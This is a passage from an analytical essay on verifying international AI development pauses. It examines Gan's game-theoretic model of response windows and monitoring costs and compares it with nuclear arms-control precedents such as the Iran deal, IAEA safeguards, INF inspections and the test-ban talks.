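Gan's simulations, which use the AI Futures Project's estimates, give an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start and 2.3% if they keep a 36-month pause. Racing from the start is worth −0.2 to the leader and waiting is worth at least that much, so the leader has no reason to restart the race if the other country cheats, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating in the first six months. Both countries keep doing safety research during the pause, which makes a later race less deadly, and from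 month 6.1 the leader would be willing to restart. Cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. The agreement is therefore least secure at the start, though only if both governments accept these estimates.

Low risk also shortens cooperation. When Gan lowers the danger so that a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the leader is willing to restart from the first day, but the countries will pay less for monitoring because avoiding a race is worth less to them. Cooperation lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

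*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. Each company sees the other's progress only after a delay, so a company that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can't remove by racing too. For example, if safety research moves at half the top speed of development and the delay is six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed progress.

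When the risk is moderate, Fudenberg and Koh find that both companies can hold to a safe pace only if the delay is below a certain length. This result, from a separately built model, supports Gan's main point. When the risk is low, the companies race whatever the delay. When it is high enough, they can hold to the safe pace however long the delay, whereas in Gan's model very high risk can ruin the agreement.

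The difference comes from how dangerous each model assumes it is to advance alone. In the economists' model, danger depends only on how far the leading company has got, so a cheat faces as much danger alone as in a race. Gan assumes that one country advancing alone is less dangerous than two racing. If a lone advance carried the same 80% risk as a race, it would be worth 0.2 in Gan's game, compared with 2.5 for complying, and nobody would need a threat to prevent it. The threat to restart is both necessary and not credible only if governments think a race would probably be fatal but a solo project probably wouldn't.

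### Rivals of similar strength

A six-month lead gives the leader much less time if its rival has as many chips. In Gan's calibration, the follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. A follower with the same computing power as the leader, and no help from diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement couldn't start at Gan's price, but it could at half that price, because the critical window would then be 3.45 months, which is shorter than the 4.4 months the follower would need to catch up.

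A leader with no advantage in chips can make up for it with a longer lead. Without diffusion, an agreement can start only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind when it has the same computing power as the leader, 7.3 months behind when it has half as much, and 4.9 months behind when it has a quarter as much.

If the two countries are equal in both chips and capability, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once. The response window depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive, which nobody knows. Gan finds that no agreement is possible if six months of full-speed progress is enough. If it takes nine months, cooperation lasts until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4.

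Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find parity dangerous in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where two states each choose between pausing and racing, without any inspectors. In their model, the temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level, because cutting corners on safety is then most likely to decide who wins. Their payoffs are also assumptions, and they note that the paper has not been peer reviewed. The agreement between the two models still gives the finding some support, since one derives it from lost time and the other from the odds of winning.

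Cooperation also depends on how the two sides would fare in an open race. If the leader expects 55% of the control instead of half, the follower has less to lose from exposure and more to gain from a secret lead, and cooperation ends in month 10.8. At 60%, it ends in month 2.9. Inspectors then have to worry about the weaker country, which may also gain least from signing.

### Slowing the clock

Gan suggests an agreement could require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, with inspectors checking it. In the simulations, this cuts the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries will then pay more for monitoring and have less reason to cheat, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The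 improvement disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

Better security would also help by reducing leaks. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Slowing diffusion therefore gains more time than this restriction on hardware, at least in a model where diffusion supplies most of the follower's progress.

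The most direct remedy is to slow the growth of computing power. Under Gan's formula for equal rivals, if a 12-month lead is decisive, cooperation lasts about 22 months when computing power doubles once a year, compared with 12 months when it doubles twice a year. Plan A's frontier pause is due to last five years, from 2035 to 2040. For cooperation to last about that long at Gan's monitoring cost, computing power would have to double no faster than roughly every three years. Under Plan A, computing power grows a hundredfold between 2033 and 2040, which means doubling about once a year.

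### What the dates rest on

Gan says that month 18.9 is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The cost of monitoring is an assumption, like the payoffs, and it looks high. At the start of the pause, each country pays 0.86 for monitoring, more than the 0.8 it costs to develop frontier AI in the model. Plan A's supporters expect verification hardware to add at most 1% to the price of a data centre, but that excludes the search for undeclared sites, which could cost far more. Still, if monitoring costs a tenth of what Gan assumes, the critical window falls to about three weeks, and timing hardly matters.

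Some other assumptions make the date too late. Gan assumes every finding is true and public. If inspectors wrongly treat an honest country as a cheat 5% of the time, cooperation becomes less valuable and cheating relatively more attractive. Putting both effects into Gan's formulas gives a critical window of 8.2 months, and cooperation ends around month 13 or 14. The formula also treats each month's chance of a finding as independent, so it overstates how much a longer window helps inspectors detect a well-hidden site.

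The countries also make only one decision in each review period. A secret project that has started can't stop, and nobody can punish the cheat after a breakout. Gan thinks repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, because each side would have future benefits to lose. But if both governments can calculate that cooperation will end around month 19, each has a reason to start preparing a secret project before then.

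The most questionable assumption in Gan's game is that a follower wins as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In the same simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower gets ahead but then slows down as it loses the benefit of diffusion. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches AI that outperforms top human experts first, in month 39.6. Gan accepts that the follower's breakout isn't decisive if what matters is reaching that level first. The clock therefore applies to a country that could do something lasting with a temporary lead, such as disabling its rival's programme.

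The game also treats a finding on the last day of the window as being as useful as one on the first. A real cheat would probably keep some of the advantage it had gained before it was exposed, like the secretly racing company in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If its payoff after a finding rises steadily from 1.0 at the start of the window to 3.2 at the end, the inspecting state needs about 2.1 times as many findings per month. At Gan's monitoring cost, the two countries couldn't afford that even at the start of the pause.

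For a hidden cluster, though, the window may not shrink. It shrinks in Gan's model because the secret project benefits from growth in computing power. A country that seized its own declared data centres would benefit, since they would have grown during the pause, but a hidden cluster grows only if its owner can keep diverting chips. If it starts with the same research capacity as Gan's follower and gets no more chips, then by Gan's equation it would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it began on the first day or two years later. Strict control over new chips would thus keep hidden clusters from catching up faster over time, and the shrinking window would be a problem mainly for declared sites.

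Gan wrote the paper alone, using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the result. Readers can run the model on a web page. As of late November 2026, there seems to be no published response from other researchers, only related work by Gan such as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which supplies the underlying model of AI progress. The game's formulas, which give the figures in the tables, are simple enough to check by hand, but the simulated catch-up times are harder to verify.

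### Games about timeliness

Inspection theorists studied the value of early detection long before AI agreements came up. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyzes a sequential game in which a violator tries to delay detection for as long as possible. In a simple version that is easy to solve by hand, an inspector makes one visit during the year and checks everything at the end of the year. No inspection misses a violation, and the violator can see the visit happen.

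The violator can start on the first day and be caught at the visit, or start just after the visit and be caught at the year-end check. The two delays add up to 12 months whatever date the inspector picks, so a violator that chooses between them by coin toss goes undetected for six months on average. The inspector can limit the delay to six months by visiting at mid-year. With three visits, the inspector does best by spacing them evenly, which limits the delay to three months.

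If the violator can't see the visit, the inspector can do better by choosing the date at random. The average delay falls to 12/e, or about 4.4 months. In this example, secrecy therefore shortens the delay by more than a month and a half.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, extend earlier single-inspection models to allow for errors. They assume that the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time between violation and detection. That suits a slow theft of nuclear material, where each month adds a similar amount, but it suits AI less well if a lead becomes decisive at some point. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001) is closer to Gan's approach because it sets a critical time after which detection counts as a failure.

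The two kinds of loss call for different inspections. If losses build up steadily, every month cut from detection time helps. If there is a deadline at six months, finding a cluster in month two is no better than finding it in month five, and the inspector should try to reduce the chance of finding it after month six. Nobody knows when the deadline is for AI, so a cautious inspectorate would prepare for both kinds of loss.

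### Iran's one-year breakout time

Negotiators built the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers around a response window they called breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* describes the measure as a creation of the talks. The deal extended breakout time from two or three months to more than 12 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*. The United States considered a year long enough to respond, as the Washington Institute (2015) noted.

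The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal applied the same logic as Gan. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* lists three elements of the deal: limits that would make a breakout take at least a year, inspections that would detect it promptly, and a mechanism for punishing it. The year gave other governments time to detect a breakout and punish it.

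Critics doubted that a year was enough. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, written during the negotiations, divides the response into finding clear evidence of a violation, agreeing that it is serious, and acting, each of which could take months. When a research institute reported that Iran had fed gas into an advanced centrifuge, the United States told Iran to stop, and Iran denied that it had broken the interim agreement. Experts also argued over whether Iran's purchases for its reactor at Arak broke that agreement or only UN sanctions. Governments that had just spent years negotiating a deal would also be reluctant to declare it broken.

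The final text limited some of these delays. Inspectors could get access to a suspicious undeclared site within 24 days, even if Iran objected. Disputes went to a Joint Commission of the parties, which the Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes as the centre of the deal's dispute procedure. If the commission couldn't settle a complaint within 35 days, any of the other parties could take the matter to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return automatically after 30 more days unless the council voted otherwise. The procedure used up about three of the 12 months. If an AI agreement took 65 days to act on a finding, cooperation in Gan's example would end between months 10 and 11 instead of in month 18.9.

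The one-year estimate didn't include the time Iran would have needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* estimated that this would take several more months, although the work would have been easier to hide. The one-year figure also covered only the centrifuges that Iran had declared. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities, a route that experts called "sneak-out". For that route, the deal relied on inspections and intelligence.

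Iran's breakout time also depended on limits that would expire. The deal limited the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060 for ten years and the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms for 15. But Iran could keep developing better centrifuges, and *One Year to Implementation of the JCPOA* (2017), from the Israeli research institute INSS, warned that Iran would be able to install them when the limits ended, which would significantly shorten its breakout time. The Washington Institute expected breakout time to fall to essentially zero by 2030 even if Iran obeyed every rule. The Arms Control Association put more weight on the monitoring that would continue until year 20, which it expected to expose any rapid expansion.

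The Iran deal is a close comparison for AI. It limited the machines but let research continue, and the window was due to shrink once the limits expired. Gan's pause stops research on more capable models but lets the number of machines grow, and the window shrinks from the first day. An AI agreement modeled on the Iran deal would limit chips, but its window would still shrink when those limits ended.

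The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, so nobody found out whether the deal would have failed as its limits expired. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020), published by JINSA, a Washington group that opposed the deal, put the breakout time at about four months in September 2020. By July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks.

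Inspectors reported throughout those years that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was growing, so other governments knew they had less and less time to respond. They used sanctions and negotiations, and Israel and the United States did not bomb the enrichment plants until June 2025. By then, Iran had spent about three years within weeks of having enough material for a bomb, but there is no public evidence that it had built one.

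Iran didn't break out even when the window was near zero, contrary to what Gan's game would suggest. It may not have wanted a bomb, or it may have expected an attack if it made one, which would be much worse than a return to an open race. The months needed to build a weapon also gave its rivals more time than the near-zero window implied. Where inspectors can visit a known plant every few days, even a two-week window can be long enough for deterrence, because Gan's formula requires less than one finding a month. Inspectors can't make these regular visits to a plant or cluster whose location they don't know.

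## How much verification is enough, and whether states would accept it

In Gan's game, a 32% chance of detection deters a calculating government, but a government that cheats anyway would still go undetected 68% of the time. Whether 32% is enough therefore depends on what the inspecting state wants from verification. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on the subject, Krass found no general answer to how much verification is enough.

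### Deterrence, assurance and military significance

Verification deters a state from cheating if the state expects to gain nothing by it, so the detection probability only has to reach the deterrence threshold. Verification gives assurance if successful cheating is unlikely, whatever the inspected state believes or wants. Under a standard of military significance, inspectors must catch any violation big enough to matter militarily, early enough for the other side to keep the cheating state from benefiting, but they may miss smaller violations.

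Deterrence is the right standard against a government that knows the probability of detection. Suppose instead that a government's estimate is normally distributed around the true probability, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. It cheats whenever its estimate falls below 32%.

| Real detection probability | Chance that it cheats | Chance that it cheats and succeeds |
|---|---|---|
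| 32% | 50% | 34% |
| 45% | 19% | 10% |
| 57% | 5% | 2% |
| 67% | 1% | 0.3% |

A margin above the threshold makes cheating rarer and less likely to succeed, but it requires more searches. If each search has an independent 25% chance of detecting cheating, two searches are enough for deterrence, but a 95% chance of detection takes 11. If officials are sure that inspectors never find anything, better detection will catch them more often but won't deter them.

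Assurance is also the better standard if the effects of one successful violation could not be undone, or if the inspecting state is tempted to cheat in case the other side is cheating. A government that has searched thoroughly and found nothing has less reason to build a hidden cluster of its own.

American officials judged verification by military significance in 1988, when the Senate debated the INF Treaty. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, defined "effective verification" as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, by the agency's deputy director, gives much the same definition and adds that the ability to detect and respond also deters violations.

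Nitze admitted that no verification regime could rule out a few hidden missiles in a country as large as the Soviet Union. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report on his testimony, he argued that Moscow could keep a militarily significant force hidden only at great cost and risk, and that without flight tests it would come to doubt that the missiles worked. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that William Colby, a former CIA director, also thought the Soviets could hide several weapons but not an effective force.

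Critics thought this standard too forgiving. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that nothing had deterred them. One of its main examples was a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Others agreed that the radar was a clear breach but thought it had little military value, so even a clear breach could leave people disagreeing about whether it was militarily significant.

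Gan's payoffs imply a threshold for which hidden clusters inspectors need to find. If a cluster lowers its owner's payoff by 0.1, the owner benefits from it, even if it is never detected, only if it has at least an 8% chance of producing a decisive lead. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the threshold falls to about 4%. Inspectors could safely ignore clusters below the threshold. A member of Plan A's team gave a hidden project a 10% chance, slightly above the 8% threshold.

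Nobody knows how many chips an 8% chance requires, and the number would fall as algorithms improved. Nitze's point about testing doesn't apply to AI either, because a country can't launch a missile secretly but can test an AI model in the room where the model was trained.

### The IAEA's numbers

The IAEA has spent decades turning these standards into numbers. According to the current edition of its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), inspections should give other countries credible, though never absolute, assurance and deter states through the risk of early detection. The agency considers the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", so it sets goals for what inspectors should detect.

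A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The last column shows how quickly inspectors aimed to detect a diversion under the IAEA's older inspection criteria.

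| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection time goal for metal is longer than the conversion time, so a state could finish the bomb parts before inspectors were due to notice. Monthly checks were already a heavy burden, and the conversion times assume the state is fully prepared.

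Inspectors also aimed for a certain chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. By convention, 90% counted as high, 50% as medium and 20% as low. In the basic inspection game, a 90% chance of detection deters a state whose gain from undetected cheating (G) is up to nine times its loss on exposure (L). A 20% chance deters only if G is at most a quarter of L, so it would not deter a state with Gan's payoffs.

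The IAEA developed its criteria between 1988 and 1995, assuming that it could not rule out any state's ability to turn diverted material into a weapon. It therefore inspected plants of the same type in much the same way everywhere. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the agency moved towards plans that cover each state as a whole, and it has written all new plans this way since 2014.

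Under these plans, analysts map every plausible way a state could acquire one significant quantity. For example, a state might divert spent fuel, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at an undeclared site. The analysts then decide how likely inspectors should be to detect each step, based on factors such as the state's nuclear industry and its record of cooperation. If inspectors had an independent 30% chance of detecting each of these three steps, they would have a 66% chance of detecting the attempt.

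Significant quantities and conversion times are still in the glossary, but detection targets now vary between countries. The analysts don't judge whether a state intends to build a bomb, so G and L do not enter the calculation directly. An international body would find it hard to publish estimates of how much each member wants a weapon.

A declaration regime could copy the method, but its numbers would go out of date. At half capacity, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about eight months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit, and 100,000 would take 23 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the smaller cluster could train an equally capable model in under three months a year later, and in under one month after two years. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in twenty years, but inspectors would have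 to keep lowering the number of chips that counts as significant.

### What inspectors learn besides the truth

Gan's model limits verification by what states will pay for it. A state may also refuse inspections that cost nothing, because inspectors could learn things that help its rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a theory of arms control on this problem. It has five premises:

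1. Two states bargain over something they both want. One of them could secretly arm, and the other could respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own.
2. Arming and conflict waste resources, so an agreement not to arm could leave both states better off.
3. The monitoring state can see something from outside, through satellites and spies, and sees more if the other state lets it in.
4. What it sees may also help it win a war or an arms race, and more access never helps it less.
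5. Neither state can bind itself. One may cheat secretly, or shut out the inspectors and then arm. The other may attack using what the inspectors have learned.

An agreement then has to meet two requirements. The arming state must be visible enough that cheating is not worthwhile, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Under the security requirement, the state must not be so exposed that its rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both requirements, there is no agreement. If what can be seen from outside meets the transparency requirement, the states need no inspections. If inspections reveal nothing useful for war, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the arming state can allow more access until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

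It is doubtful that enough openness would always expose hidden clusters. Coe and Vaynman assume that full cooperation could make detection certain, which is plausible for a shipyard but much less so for every warehouse and basement in a country the size of China.

Under Gan's payoffs, the two requirements can conflict. Let z be the chance that the inspecting state could use the inspectors' information to cripple its rival's AI programme and advance alone, and suppose that a failed attempt starts a race. Breaking the agreement then yields an expected 3.2z + 1.0(1 − z), which is more than the 2.5 from complying if z is above 68%. The highest safe value of z is always 1 − p*, where p* is the deterrence threshold.

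| Payoffs | Detection probability needed to deter | Highest safe z |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's | 32% | 68% |
| Control worth 8 instead of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Gan's, but no risk of AI catastrophe | 70% | 30% |

Suppose that watching from outside gives a 15% chance of detection and a z of 10%, visits to declared sites give 35% and 40%, and short-notice visits anywhere give 60% and 75%. With Gan's payoffs, only visits to declared sites work. With the payoffs in the other two rows, none of the three arrangements works. Governments that care more about winning need to see more of what their rivals are doing, but are less willing to reveal their own activities.

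These figures leave out retaliation. An attack on Chinese or American data centres could start a nuclear war, so the highest safe z between those two countries is probably much greater than in the table. A weaker state would have more reason to worry about attack, as would any state that feared covert sabotage.

### Warships, missiles and palaces

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases include several agreements that worked. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the yards. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, so checking a limit on air forces would have required intrusive visits. Britain refused them, partly to hide that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

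The INF Treaty became possible when the two sides settled on less intrusive inspections. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspecting missile facilities anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The later proposal put permanent monitors at a single factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military strength.

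Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors to protect himself, not to keep Iran guessing about his weapons. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The sites he resisted opening were mostly his palaces and the offices of the organisation that both hid his weapons programmes and guarded his life. They conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had not threatened his security. That goes too far, since Iraq gave inspectors immediate access in the last months before the war and the United States invaded anyway.

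The three arms races they study, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases show convincingly that secrecy often hindered agreement, but not that it was always the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides first have to be open to a deal. Vaynman has since argued, in a 2026 book summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that uncertainty created by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

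### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

For verification, data centres lie somewhere between warships and aircraft factories. They are large and draw a lot of power, but the same chips can switch between running a chatbot and working for an intelligence agency within a day. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the mixture of civilian and military uses affects arms control. It compares, for example, missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

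*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The agreement is meant to give early warning and does not require either side to stop. Daley points out that a state that expects its lead to bring a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join.

To check a declared run, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network layouts and records of use. These would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for secret work. Even monthly totals could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Inspectors could also learn research methods and take them home. In Gan's model, a follower's early progress comes mostly from learning from the leader, so inspections that leaked methods would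 shorten the response window they were meant to protect.

Daley mainly argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive inspections and so increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis doesn't end this cycle, because software that detects a forbidden training run in the data can also extract secrets from it. States would also have to worry about what future software might find in old records.

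In the earlier example, suppose better software raised the detection probability of visits to declared sites from 35% to 50%, but also raised z from 40% to 70%. With Gan's payoffs, a workable agreement would have become unworkable. If z had risen only to 50%, the agreement would have improved. Daley measures neither effect, so the argument shows that monitoring can backfire but not how often it would.

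Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, attribute the success of the first superpower talks on limiting strategic arms partly to satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without entering its territory. Better satellite searches for hidden clusters would help in the same way, since the inspected state would not have to hand over anything new. Daley's warning applies more to declared sites, where inspectors depend on records that the inspected state supplies.

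The problem is worst for challenge inspections, because a state would do best to hide a cluster on a military base, where it also has the strongest honest reason to keep inspectors out. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Iran deal covered reactors and centrifuge plants thoroughly but did not monitor military bases. If an AI agreement left a similar gap, a competent cheat would use it, and detection there would depend on satellites and informants alone.

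### Showing less

Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that information about compliance can be separated from everything else. Engineers would test how much information each device leaks, including when it is queried repeatedly and when its output is combined with other data. The agreement would limit how long inspectors could keep records, and the inspected state could check what they had collected. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole regime could withstand a hostile government. Rules about inspectors' records would not bind intelligence agencies that gather information elsewhere.

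Chips could also use cryptography to prove that a computation stayed within the rules without revealing what it was. Daley agrees that this can limit what a proof reveals, under stated assumptions, but notes that mathematics can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept. The proofs also don't help find a hidden cluster, because its operators wouldn't submit any.

Another option is an independent inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman say this would remove the problem in principle, provided that both sides trusted it to report violations and to keep spies out. The UN inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out. An independent body would also be unusual between two rivals. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a short study from an online research sprint, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61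 verification arrangements under two-country agreements. International bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge-type checks in the study's data, although they ran only about a fifth of all arrangements.

A search for a hidden cluster may need to reveal less than an inspection of a declared one, because inspectors would only have to establish whether a building holds thousands of running chips. Since 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, inspectors could measure the building's power supply and heat output while the owner covered everything else. An ordinary warehouse would pass at once, but a base with a large radar or a weapons laboratory might not, and its owner would have to show more or remain under suspicion.

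### Three inspections or seven

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Instruments outside a country could detect most explosions in the air and under water, but an underground test could look like an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit the site to tell the difference, looking for evidence such as radioactive debris. By early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven.

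Dresher's RAND paper studied how to allocate a few inspections among many suspicious events. Suppose there are 30 ambiguous events a year and an inspection always recognises a nuclear test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 28% |
| 7 | 23% | 56% |

If a state would gain a tenth as much from an undetected test as it would lose from exposure, its threshold is 9%, and three inspections are enough. If the gain would equal the loss, the threshold is 50%, and even seven inspections would not deter a single test, though they would deter a series of three. The choice between three and seven inspections matters only for payoffs between these two cases, and neither government could know whether the other's payoffs were in that range.

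Daley makes a similar point without the arithmetic. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who found that experts' evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards but doesn't determine which one to adopt. One dispute was about hiding a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheat could easily dig the cavity in secret, while supporters stressed how hard that would be.

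Secrecy was part of the disagreement, because Khrushchev regarded inspections as a cover for spying. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal and banned only those in the air, in space and under water, where they could verify compliance without inspections. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this pattern.

It explains the gap between three and seven inspections less well. If three were safe for the Soviet Union, it is hard to see how five could have exposed it to attack. Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between him and Kennedy, that he had talked his colleagues into three because he believed Washington would accept that number, and that he felt humiliated when it did not. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought seven were too few.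 The two sides had also not agreed on how inspections would work. Weapons designers in both countries wanted to keep testing, and they did so underground for decades.

Better seismic instruments later left fewer ambiguous events, so each permitted inspection was more useful and the number allowed mattered less. From 1976, an international group spent two decades developing and testing a shared seismic network, which became part of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley recommends similar joint trials for AI monitoring, but on a much faster schedule.

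The same holds for hidden clusters. With seven challenge inspections a year, an inspecting state could reach Gan's 32% only if its other evidence had narrowed the search to 22 buildings. With three, it would have to narrow it to nine.
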